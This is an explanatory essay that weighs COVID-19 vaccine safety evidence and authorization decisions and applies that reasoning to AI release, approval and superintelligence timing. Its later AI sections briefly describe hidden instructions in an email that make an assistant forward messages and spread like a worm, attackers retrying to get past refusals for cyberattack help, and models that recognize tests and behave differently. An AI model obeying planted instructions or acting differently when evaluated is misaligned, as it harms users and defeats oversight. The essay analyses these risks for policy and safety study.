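The best long-term evidence on deaths comes from France. *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality* (Semenzato et al., 2025) used national health records to compare 22.8 million adults aged 18 to 59 who had a first mRNA dose between May and October 2021 with 5.9 million who were still unvaccinated that November. Over a median of 45 months, 0.43 percent of the vaccinated group died, compared with 0.55 percent of the unvaccinated group. After adjustment for age, existing illnesses and other differences, vaccinated people were 74 percent less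 likely to die in hospital of COVID-19 and 25 percent less likely to die of any cause.

The vaccine cannot account for all of the second figure. The gap in deaths was about as large when the researchers left out deaths from severe COVID-19, and there is no reason to think the vaccine prevents cancer or car accidents. People who got vaccinated were probably already healthier and more careful, in ways that medical records do not capture. Epidemiologists call this the healthy vaccinee effect.

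This effect could also hide an injury. Suppose that the vaccine killed some recipients, but that they would otherwise have been so much healthier than the unvaccinated that their death rate still came out 25 percent lower. Applying the adjusted figure to the unvaccinated group's death rate gives a rough idea of how much healthier they would have to be:

| Rate of hidden deaths from the vaccine | How much lower the vaccinated group's death rate would have been without it |
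|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 1 in 16,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% |

The French study could have missed a fatal injury in 1 recipient in 1,000 only if the groups had differed implausibly in health. A fatal injury in 1 in 16,000, the rate of narcolepsy among young Finns given Pandemrix, would be almost undetectable. The study is therefore good evidence against the widespread late deaths that some people feared in 2020, but it cannot rule out a rare fatal injury. It also provides little evidence about deaths soon after vaccination, because it included only people alive on November 1, 2021. Studies of particular illnesses are better suited to finding rare injuries, if researchers think to look for them.

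### How many lives the vaccines saved

The best-known estimates of lives saved differ by a factor of about eight. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries in its first year. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimated 2.5 million through October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million.

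No count of lives saved is possible, because nobody can observe the same pandemic without vaccines. Both teams had to estimate how many people would have died. In its simplest form, the calculation is

lives saved = people vaccinated × chance of infection × infection fatality rate × efficacy against death

Vaccinating a billion people over 60 saves 3.75 million lives if they have a 50 percent chance of infection, the fatality rate is 1 percent and the vaccine is 75 percent effective. If the fatality rate is 3 percent, it saves 11.25 million. The two teams already disagreed about the fatality rate before their dispute over vaccines, since Ioannidis had estimated much lower rates in 2020 than most other researchers.

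They also made other choices that widen the gap:

- Watson and colleagues simulated the spread of the virus, so their total includes unvaccinated people who escaped infection because others were immune. That accounts for about a fifth of it. Ioannidis and colleagues counted only the direct protection of vaccinated people.
- Watson and colleagues fitted their model to excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number, many of which no country had recorded as COVID-19. Using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths reduced their estimate to 14.4 million.
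- Their simulation without vaccines assumed that people and governments would have behaved as they actually did. In a much deadlier wave, people would probably have stayed at home more and governments would have tightened restrictions, so the estimate is likely to be too high as a count of lives.

Even the lower estimate implies a large benefit of one life saved per 5,400 doses, or about 185 per million. By comparison, the clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine killed perhaps 2 to 4 people per million recipients. Ioannidis and colleagues also found that 90 percent of the people saved were aged 60 or over, and only 0.01 percent were children and adolescents. That is about 250 children and adolescents worldwide, or well below one for every million vaccinated. If this is right, even a very rare fatal injury could change the balance of risks and benefits for healthy children.

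### The memo on child deaths

On November 28, 2025, Vinay Prasad, who then held Peter Marks's old job at the FDA, wrote to his staff that at least 10 American children had died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. His email, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (2025), cited an initial staff analysis of 96 deaths reported to the national adverse event system. Prasad said the true number was higher because many deaths go unreported, and that nobody knew whether vaccinating healthy children had saved more of them than it had killed. He did not doubt that vaccination had helped old people without immunity.

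The email described none of the cases. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) reported that twelve former FDA commissioners criticized the email and pointed out that agency staff had reviewed such reports before and reached different conclusions. Some other doctors and scientists went further and said that no evidence linked the vaccines to a child's death, according to Reader Supported News' *Yes, Some Children May Have Died From COVID Shots*.

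The staff review became public in May 2026, when the Republican senator Ron Johnson attached it to a letter, Johnson (2026), accusing earlier officials of hiding vaccine injuries. FDA medical officers had read each report, along with any medical records and autopsies, and classified the deaths on a World Health Organization scale:

| Category | Meaning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | No other explanation fits | 0 |
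| Probable | Another cause is unlikely | 2 |
| Possible | Another cause could also explain the death | 5 |
| Unlikely | The timing is improbable, or another cause is plausible | 62 |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information | 27 |

The seven children in the probable and possible groups were aged 7 to 16, and all had received Pfizer's vaccine. Five had myocarditis. The reviewers considered two of the deaths probable, those of a 13-year-old boy who fell ill three days after his second dose and a 7-year-old boy who fell ill 12 days after his first. For several of the other children, there was a competing explanation, such as traces of parvovirus B19 in the heart. This virus can cause myocarditis but is also common in healthy hearts.

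Prasad's figure of 10 deaths came from career staff. Tracy Beth Hoeg, the FDA official who had started looking into the reports, writes in *New information on 10 deaths in children* that the staff first judged 10 deaths probably or possibly related to vaccination. By December 5 they had moved three of these to other categories. Prasad's error was to say the children died "because of" vaccination. Something else may explain a "possible" case equally well, and the review itself warns that people may misread "possible" as "related."

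The opposite claim was also wrong. BioSpace's headline, *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination*, is accurate, but the absence of certain cases is not very reassuring. To call a drug reaction certain, reviewers look for evidence such as whether the symptoms stop when the patient stops taking the drug and, if necessary, return when the patient resumes it. Reviewers cannot get this evidence for a death after an injection. The reviewers took the cases seriously enough to recommend that the vaccines' labels mention fatal myocarditis.

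### How common such deaths could be

Six of the seven children were aged 13 to 16. About 18 million Americans aged 12 to 17 took at least one dose, so if the vaccine caused all six deaths, the rate was about 1 in 3 million. In June 2021 the US advisory committee had estimated that vaccination would prevent one or two deaths per million in this age group over four months. The vaccine would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused unless the true number caused was about three to six times the reported number. By the lower estimate of Ioannidis and colleagues, the deaths prevented and caused would be nearly equal.

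The number of unreported deaths therefore matters. Johnson cites a 2010 study in which fewer than 1 percent of adverse events reached the reporting system. If that were true of these deaths, the vaccine would have killed about 600 American teenagers, or 33 per million. South Korea's surveillance covered 3.7 million vaccinated adolescents and found 184 confirmed cases of myocarditis or a related inflammation but no deaths, according to *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article by the physician Jake Scott for CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. At 33 per million, about 120 of those adolescents would have died. Deaths were probably also reported far more completely than minor reactions such as sore arms, because the emergency authorizations required vaccinators to report every death, whatever its cause.

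Scott also cites follow-up studies of patients with myocarditis. Of 333 young patients at 38 US hospitals, none died of heart disease or needed a transplant, although 60 percent of those who had a later heart scan still had abnormalities. In France, 0.2 percent of 558 patients with myocarditis after vaccination died within 18 months of leaving hospital, compared with 1.3 percent of those whose myocarditis followed COVID-19. These studies support the view that most patients recover, but they leave out anyone who died before reaching a hospital, like two of the boys in the FDA review, who were found dead in bed.

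Prasad also argues in the email that comparing myocarditis from the vaccine with myocarditis from the virus is misleading, because vaccinated people catch the virus anyway. He says the right comparison is between the vaccine plus the virus and the virus alone. That is correct, and the earlier formula for late harm uses the same comparison. But the formula also includes the share of the infection's harm that the vaccine prevents, and he gives no estimate of that share.

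### American policy in late 2026

In a further letter in June 2026, Johnson (2026) asked whether the FDA had ever acted on the advice to change the labels. The dispute was still going on in November. *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (Raflik, 2026) reports on a second FDA review, which examined 88 deaths among young adults and found three possibly related to vaccination. All three were women aged 19 to 21 who developed myocarditis after a second dose. Young men have a higher risk of myocarditis, so this is another case in which a few early reports are a poor guide to who is most at risk.

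By September, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which usually advises Americans on vaccines, had stopped making decisions about its recommendations, according to Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026). PBS News' *Top U.S. doctors offer updated flu and COVID vaccine recommendations* (2026) reported that medical societies issued their own recommendations for COVID-19 and flu vaccines that month, hoping to reduce the confusion caused by the government's changing advice.

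In October the government announced a clinic for people who fall ill after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report adverse events, as CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* describes. Payment could reduce underreporting, but it would also lead to more reports of coincidental illnesses, so an increase in reports after the change would not be a sign that vaccines had become more dangerous.

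Officials had also told FDA scientists to withdraw two studies of COVID-19 vaccine safety that journals had already accepted. CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe* reports that a government spokesman confirmed this to the New York Times and said the conclusions went beyond the data. If the conclusions were too broad, the scientists could have narrowed them and still published the studies, which would have let others check the data.

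### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In one of their experiments, participants read about a surgeon who operated on a patient despite a known risk of death. Participants rated the decision to operate higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions.

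An outcome can still be evidence about a decision when we don't know how it was made. Suppose 2 percent of the vaccines approved by a careful regulator prove harmful, compared with 15 percent for a reckless one, and we start out thinking a regulator is equally likely to be either kind. If a vaccine it approved proves harmful, the chance that the regulator was reckless rises from 50 to 88 percent, but if the vaccine proves safe, the chance falls only to 46 percent. One good result is therefore weak evidence of care. Once we can read what the regulator knew and how it reasoned, the result adds little.

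A fair judgment depends on four things:

- the evidence the decider had, or could have obtained in time;
- the alternatives that were available;
- how much was at stake for each group of people;
- what the decider planned to do to detect and correct a mistake.

### Authorization after two months

The FDA had strong trial evidence of benefit in December 2020, and the main alternative was to wait for six months of follow-up. Among people like the 72-year-old in the earlier example, another four months without a vaccine would have meant about 13 extra deaths per 10,000. That wait would probably not have revealed the clots or the myocarditis. So authorization was the right decision for older adults, and it would have been right even if a rare late injury had appeared in 2023.

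The decision was harder to defend for 16- and 17-year-olds, because the trial had included few of them and they had little to gain. The FDA could have authorized the vaccine for adults first. That would have done little harm, because there were not enough doses for teenagers that winter anyway. The vaccine's later record in this age group, reassuring or not, doesn't change this judgment.

Plans for detecting mistakes were uneven. The reporting system picked up the clotting problem with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from only six cases. But companies and regulators had not arranged to keep the placebo groups, and the FDA did not formally assess until 2025 whether vaccination had caused each reported child death.

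Johnson's letters describe another weakness. In March 2021 an FDA data expert, Ana Szarfman, warned senior officials that their method of searching the reports could miss signals through "masking." Such methods compare an illness's share of the reports for one vaccine with its share for other products. Suppose an illness makes up 2 percent of the reports for both Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines but 1 percent of those for older vaccines. If half of the comparison reports for Pfizer's vaccine come from Moderna's, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, and the signal may go unnoticed. Szarfman's newer method produced about 25 signals that the old one had missed. Johnson does not show that these signals reflected real injuries, but the FDA was relying on surveillance to make up for short trials, so it had a strong reason to investigate them.

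People could support the authorization and still oppose later vaccine policies. Krause and Gruber defended the two-month standard in 2020. According to Prasad's email, they left the FDA in 2021 because they disagreed with offering annual boosters to everyone regardless of age and with the push for full approval.

### Russia's approval before phase 3

Russia took a risk with Sputnik V that appears to have turned out well. In February 2021, its developers reported an efficacy of 91.6 percent from a phase 3 trial of about 20,000 people, although outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in their data.

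The approval was still a bad decision. The early trials were too small to rule out injuries rarer than about 1 in 25, and nobody had shown that the vaccine prevented disease. At the usual phase 3 failure rate, a government that approved ten vaccines on similar evidence should expect one or two to fail. Russia would have done better to run the large trial first and offer places in it to people at high risk.

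Lewis and Bonsall's model supports early use of an unproven vaccine by some very old people with high exposure. But Russia first registered Sputnik V only for ages 18 to 60, which excluded the people with the most to gain. The registration did not allow wide use until January 2021, so the government had some time to find a mistake. This delay made the decision less reckless than the announcement suggested, but it also meant that registering the vaccine in August brought little benefit.

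### A young adult who waited

Using the earlier illustrative figures, a healthy 20-year-old who put off vaccination for two months in early 2021 raised their risk of death by about 4 in a million. A small chance of learning something important was enough to justify that risk. Some people who waited for an mRNA vaccine instead of taking AstraZeneca's avoided a clot, and a few must have died of COVID-19 in the meantime. Neither outcome shows whether waiting was wise, because everyone who waited faced the same odds.

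Waiting was easier to justify for someone who worked alone at home than for someone who cared for an unvaccinated grandparent, especially once studies began to show that the vaccines reduced transmission. It also mattered whether the person had a plan. A young man who decided in April 2021 to look again in July would have learned about myocarditis, seen that most cases were mild, and been able to choose a longer gap between doses. By that summer, when nearly half of KFF's wait-and-see group was still unvaccinated, another two months of waiting could reveal little about harms that begin within weeks. Anyone still waiting for safety data needed some idea of what those data might show and when they would arrive.

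## How far the reasoning applies to AI systems

Governments face a similar choice about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), in which more than 100 experts review the evidence on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task), describes an "evidence dilemma." AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work or, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, may inhibit innovation. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

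Waiting for evidence has a different effect on AI than on vaccines. Companies can't sell a vaccine without a regulator's permission, so waiting keeps it off the market. But companies can release most AI models without permission, so people keep using the models while the government waits.

The case for authorizing the vaccines in December 2020 depended on six conditions, which hold to different degrees for AI:

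- Earlier vaccines were a reasonable guide to the new ones.
- One person's injury would not spread to others.
- Governments could stop vaccinating if a harm appeared.
- People would get the same product that the trials had tested.
- Most harms would begin soon enough for investigators to see them.
- Going without a vaccine was known to be deadly.

### Earlier models as a guide

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that a model had taken over a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on this network, while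 two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. Eleven successes in eleven runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the test network is at least 76 percent. A hundred failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would have put an upper bound of 3 percent on that model's success rate, but would have put no bound on its successor's. The institute had spent five months on the test, and its chief executive wrote that it had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer."

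The jump looks smaller in other tests. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The two sets of results are compatible, because an attack on a whole network succeeds only if every step does. A model that succeeds at each of 20 steps 80 percent of the time completes all of them about 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes all of them 82 percent of the time. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability, and people who watch only for complete attacks will get little warning.

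Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company because nobody was defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not reflect public use, as the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes. But these conditions don't explain why one model always failed and the next always succeeded.

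Earlier models are still a good guide to familiar faults. Chatbots have always made up some facts, and a new one will probably do so too, at a rate its developer can measure. Earlier models are a poor guide to new abilities, though. The FDA had a similar problem with mRNA vaccines, but it had no reason to expect each new vaccine to be more potent than the last, whereas AI companies deliberately make new models more capable.

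### Faults that every user shares

A vaccine injury affects only the person who has it. If a vaccine injures 1 recipient in 16,000 and 100 million people take it, about 6,250 will be injured, and the actual number will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that. If a model with 100 million users has a 1 in 16,000 chance of having a flaw that harms all of them, the expected number of people harmed is also 6,250, but the flaw will harm either all 100 million users or none of them.

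Shared flaws also make testing less informative. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so each of the 21,720 vaccinated volunteers counts as a separate chance to see an injury. The same number of people using a model with a shared flaw may provide little more than one chance to see it, because the flaw might appear only in circumstances that none of them has met. For example, an attacker might discover wording that gets past a model's refusals, and the same wording would then work for anyone that same day.

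Many of a chatbot's errors are closer to the vaccine case, because bad medical advice to one user does not cause bad advice to the next. AI companies can test for errors like these far more thoroughly than vaccine makers can, since they can run a million simulated conversations without putting anyone at risk. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a particular error would rule out a rate above about 1 in 330,000, if real users ask similar questions.

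AI can also harm people who never used it, whereas vaccination tends to protect even some of the people who refuse it. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network harms patients who had no say in the model's release. But hospitals and software companies can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them, so its net effect on other people could be good or bad.

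### Withdrawing a model

A hosted AI model, which runs only on its developer's computers, is easier to withdraw than a vaccine. The developer can switch it off for everyone within hours, although that will not return stolen data or repair damage already done.

Published models are different because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run the model, alter it or pass it on. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw in it, Moonshot can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one.

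Bernanke's rule gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a hidden flaw does one unit of harm each day, and delaying release by a month to look for it forgoes five units of benefit. If the developer of a hosted model would notice the flaw and withdraw the model after 10 days, releasing it by mistake does 10 units of harm. The delay is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of revealing the flaw (5 ÷ 10). If people would keep using a published model for two years, the mistake does 730 units of harm, and a 0.7 percent chance is enough. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds are likely to differ greatly whenever a developer monitors its hosted model well.

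Monitoring does not help if the company hides what it finds. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) discusses this danger in the context of driverless cars. The US regulator lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and orders recalls afterward if the evidence justifies them. General Motors concealed a defective ignition switch for ten years, and at least 124 people died. An AI company can withdraw its product faster than a carmaker, but it may have the same reasons to keep the product on the market.

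### A product that keeps changing

The people vaccinated in December 2020 got the same vaccine as the trial volunteers. AI companies often replace or adjust their models, and users find new purposes for them, so evidence can go out of date within months.

Driverless cars are a simple example. When Cooper and Levy wrote, about 35,000 Americans died on the roads each year. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so there was about one death per 86 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 260 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than ordinary driving. If the manufacturer then changes the driving software substantially, some of those miles no longer count as evidence that the cars are safe.

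Changes can also make a product safer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's newer model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. But the newer model is also better at carrying out an attack when it does help. A rough estimate of the danger combines the two:

chance of a successful attack = chance that the model helps × chance that its help is enough

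With Irregular's figures for hard tasks, the chance of a successful attack in a single attempt falls from 7 percent (0.41 × 0.17) to 3 percent (0.085 × 0.39). But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts to get past the refusals gets help from the older model almost every time and from the newer one 59 percent of the time. For that attacker, the chance of success rises from 17 to 23 percent. These numbers are only an illustration because the companies used different tasks, and OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, which could stop an attacker before the tenth attempt. Still, the same update could reduce the danger from casual misuse while increasing the danger from determined attackers.

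Another difficulty is that some models can tell whether they are being tested and change their behavior, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in use, and running the same test on more conversations would not reveal this. Medicine has no close parallel, because a volunteer's immune system responds to a vaccine in the same way whether or not the injection is part of a trial.

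### Eight weeks of persuasion

The FDA's argument that most vaccine injuries begin within six weeks was plausible partly because exposure to a vaccine is brief. People use a chatbot repeatedly, perhaps for years, so there is no similar reason to expect its effects to appear early. Those effects could include a slow change in what people believe.

AI can be very persuasive in a single conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed minds more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. In another experiment, AI was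 nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, looked at longer use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up;
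- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through an argument they did not ask for.

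That is good evidence against a large, fast effect from covert persuasion, but it doesn't rule out the slow effect. The total after eight weeks doesn't show whether the effect would level off at 1 point or keep growing. If each eight weeks added another point, opinion would move by 6.5 points in a year and by more than 30 in five years. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people whose chatbot argues about many related subjects might change their opinions more.

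Even a shift of 1 percentage point could matter if a company or government pushed everyone in the same direction, because among 100 million users it would change a million people's answers. In the experiment, supporters and opponents heard arguments against their own side, so their shifts would partly cancel out in a national poll.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. If AI had already transformed elections, someone would probably have noticed. But a gradual shift of a point or two would be hard to separate from everything else that changes opinion, and no system collects reports of it the way health agencies collect reports of illness after vaccination. To find such a shift, researchers would need to keep a randomly chosen comparison group for years. That would be even harder than keeping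 a vaccine trial's placebo group, because participants could open another chatbot at any time.

### What people lose by waiting

In the winter of 2020–21, anyone could estimate the harm of delaying vaccines from the number of people dying of COVID-19. A similar estimate is possible for driverless cars, since road statistics already include the deaths they might prevent. Cooper and Levy cite an official estimate that human factors such as speeding and drunkenness contribute to 94 percent of US crashes. If driverless cars halved the death rate, each year of delay nationwide would result in about 17,500 more deaths. But nobody can assume that reduction in advance, whereas trials had measured the vaccines' efficacy before regulators authorized them.

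For general-purpose models, people disagree even about what kind of benefit to expect. A model might help researchers find treatments, or it might mainly help people write emails. Suppose that releasing a model brings forward by one day a treatment that prevents 1 percent of the world's deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, so the earlier release saves about 1,700 lives. If the release brings no treatment forward, people may lose only convenience and income from a short delay. Supporters of fast release therefore need to explain which benefit arrives sooner and by how much. Critics can't assume that a delay is harmless just because nobody can name the people it harms.

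### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people should launch it if the launch might kill everyone but might also lead to cures for aging and disease. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will die before long without it.

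His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If a successful launch reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. This is a break-even point for average life expectancy, not a recommendation to accept a 97 percent risk. It also depends heavily on the promised cure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent.

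The choice between now and never leaves out waiting for safer technology, which Bostrom adds next. Let P be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, k the yearly rate at which research reduces that chance, and m a person's yearly chance of dying from other causes. In a slightly simplified version of his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as

k × P > m × (1 − P)

The left side is the reduction in risk from another year of research. The right side is the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded. A constant yearly risk that matches 40 years of life expectancy is 2.5 percent. With that value of m, the best waiting times are:

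| Time for research to halve the risk | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | launch now | launch now | 23 years |
| 7 years | launch now | 9 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 1 month | 5 months | 7 months | 8 months |

When the starting risk is 50 percent, an early launch is favored if safety research is very slow, because waiting is nearly useless, and also if it is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary. Bostrom finds the same pattern. In his model, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, while expecting a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. For many sets of assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

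The constant death rate overstates the harm of delay in the early years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. That is less than a third of the 2.5 percent used in the formula, because most people are far from old age. Using 0.75 percent instead lengthens the nine-year wait in the table to about 20 years. For people alive today, the wait would be between nine and 20 years, since their risk of death will rise as they age.

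The average also obscures a conflict between old and young. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and research halves that risk every seven years, so that waiting a year reduces it by about 1.9 percentage points. A 20-year-old, who has only about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in that year, should want to wait, while someone with a 10 percent chance should want to launch. Governments resolved the same conflict over vaccines by vaccinating older people first, but they couldn't launch superintelligence only for the old, because a failure would kill everyone.

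Bostrom's argument establishes that refusing a dangerous technology can also lead to deaths. It is weaker as a guide to when to launch, because nobody has measured P, k or the size of the medical benefit. Medical progress from ordinary research or from AI short of superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful, because more people would live to see a later launch.

### The case for more caution than a vaccine needs

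In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. A preface to the online version acknowledges that an overall judgment would involve other important factors, and that he has set aside the aim of minimizing the risk of human extinction.

That choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose an immediate, successful launch would prevent all deaths. If only the deaths of living people count, and each counts equally, a year's delay means that 0.75 percent of the population dies, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If losing all future generations is nine times as bad as the death of everyone alive, extinction becomes ten times as bad, and a reduction of about 0.075 points is enough. Many people who care about future generations would give them more weight than that.

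The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises a further objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He argues that most people do not want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He suspects that most would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the point is reasonable, since people care about their children, their projects and the survival of the world as well as their own lifespan.

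Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population instead. This is a serious difference from vaccination. Chappell's argument for early access relied on willing recipients, and people could refuse the vaccine, but refusing to take part in the launch of superintelligence would not save anyone if it went wrong. A majority vote would stop a few companies from deciding for everyone, but it would still expose the minority to the risk, and a vote against launching would leave people with fatal illnesses to die without a cure they wanted.

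Staged release and hedging, which were possible with vaccines, are also not possible when harm is irreversible and shared by everyone. If the first failure kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it, and there is no second population on which to try another policy. This justifies requiring more evidence before releasing an AI system that could cause such harm than before releasing a vaccine, even if the average risk per person is the same.

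The vaccine debates do not justify banning everything that could conceivably lead to extinction. Such a ban would rest on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. An opponent could reverse the result by naming a catastrophe that superintelligence might prevent, such as war or engineered diseases, which Bostrom mentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, avoid this weakness by arguing that launching a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their conclusion depends on how well they support that probability, and experts disagree on how likely extinction is.

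### An email summary and a frontier model

Most decisions about AI have far lower stakes. For example, a company might want its chatbot to summarize users' emails. The table compares that feature with the vaccines and with a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

| | COVID-19 vaccine, December 2020 | Email summaries | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are earlier products a good guide? | Mostly, though mRNA was new | Yes | For familiar faults, but not for new abilities |
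| Who is harmed if it fails? | Individual recipients | Mostly users | Possibly millions of people, including nonusers |
| Can the provider stop it? | Yes, but not undo injections | Yes, quickly | Yes if hosted, no if the weights are public |
| How soon would harm appear? | Usually within weeks | Usually within days | Unknown |
| What does a few months' delay cost? | Many deaths among old people | Some wasted time | Disputed, from very little to many lives |

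The case for releasing the email feature on thin data is in some ways stronger than the case for the vaccines, even though the feature would save no lives. Its worst likely errors are missed appointments and leaked messages, and the company can switch it off. A companion chatbot for children is also an ordinary product, but its harms might develop over years of use, and being able to switch it off is less reassuring if nobody would know when to do so.

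For a frontier model, the decision depends most on whether its new abilities could cause large or irreversible harm. A hosted model that writes somewhat better prose than its predecessor needs little more evidence than the email feature does. A developer should require much stronger evidence before publishing the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks, because published weights can never be taken back.

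A small change can also move a product from one category to the other. If the email assistant can send messages and open attachments on its own, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that make it forward the message to everyone in the user's address book. The recipients' assistants could then do the same, spreading the fault from user to user like an infection.

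## Approval, staged release and pauses for AI

Someone has to decide which new models can be released as freely as the email summaries and which need stronger evidence first. For vaccines, a regulator makes that decision. In 2023 the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked the US Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what such a system needs to work.

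### Approval before release

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The tests and the power to refuse reinforce each other. Regulators usually demand more evidence than a company would collect on its own, so companies test more. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well because much of their future profit depends on products they have yet to submit for approval. If a government required tests but could not refuse permission, companies would lose most of these incentives.

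Drug regulators know what the product is, which companies make it and which injuries to look for first, such as liver damage. Companies also can't easily run a large trial in secret. Much less of this is true of AI.

Developers and their customers can retrain a model or build it into software that acts on its own, so a regulator would have to decide which changes make it a new product. A company that sells an AI service may also have licensed the model from another developer and know too little about it to test it well.

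Testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that nobody knows whether regulators can assign useful probabilities to AI's risks.

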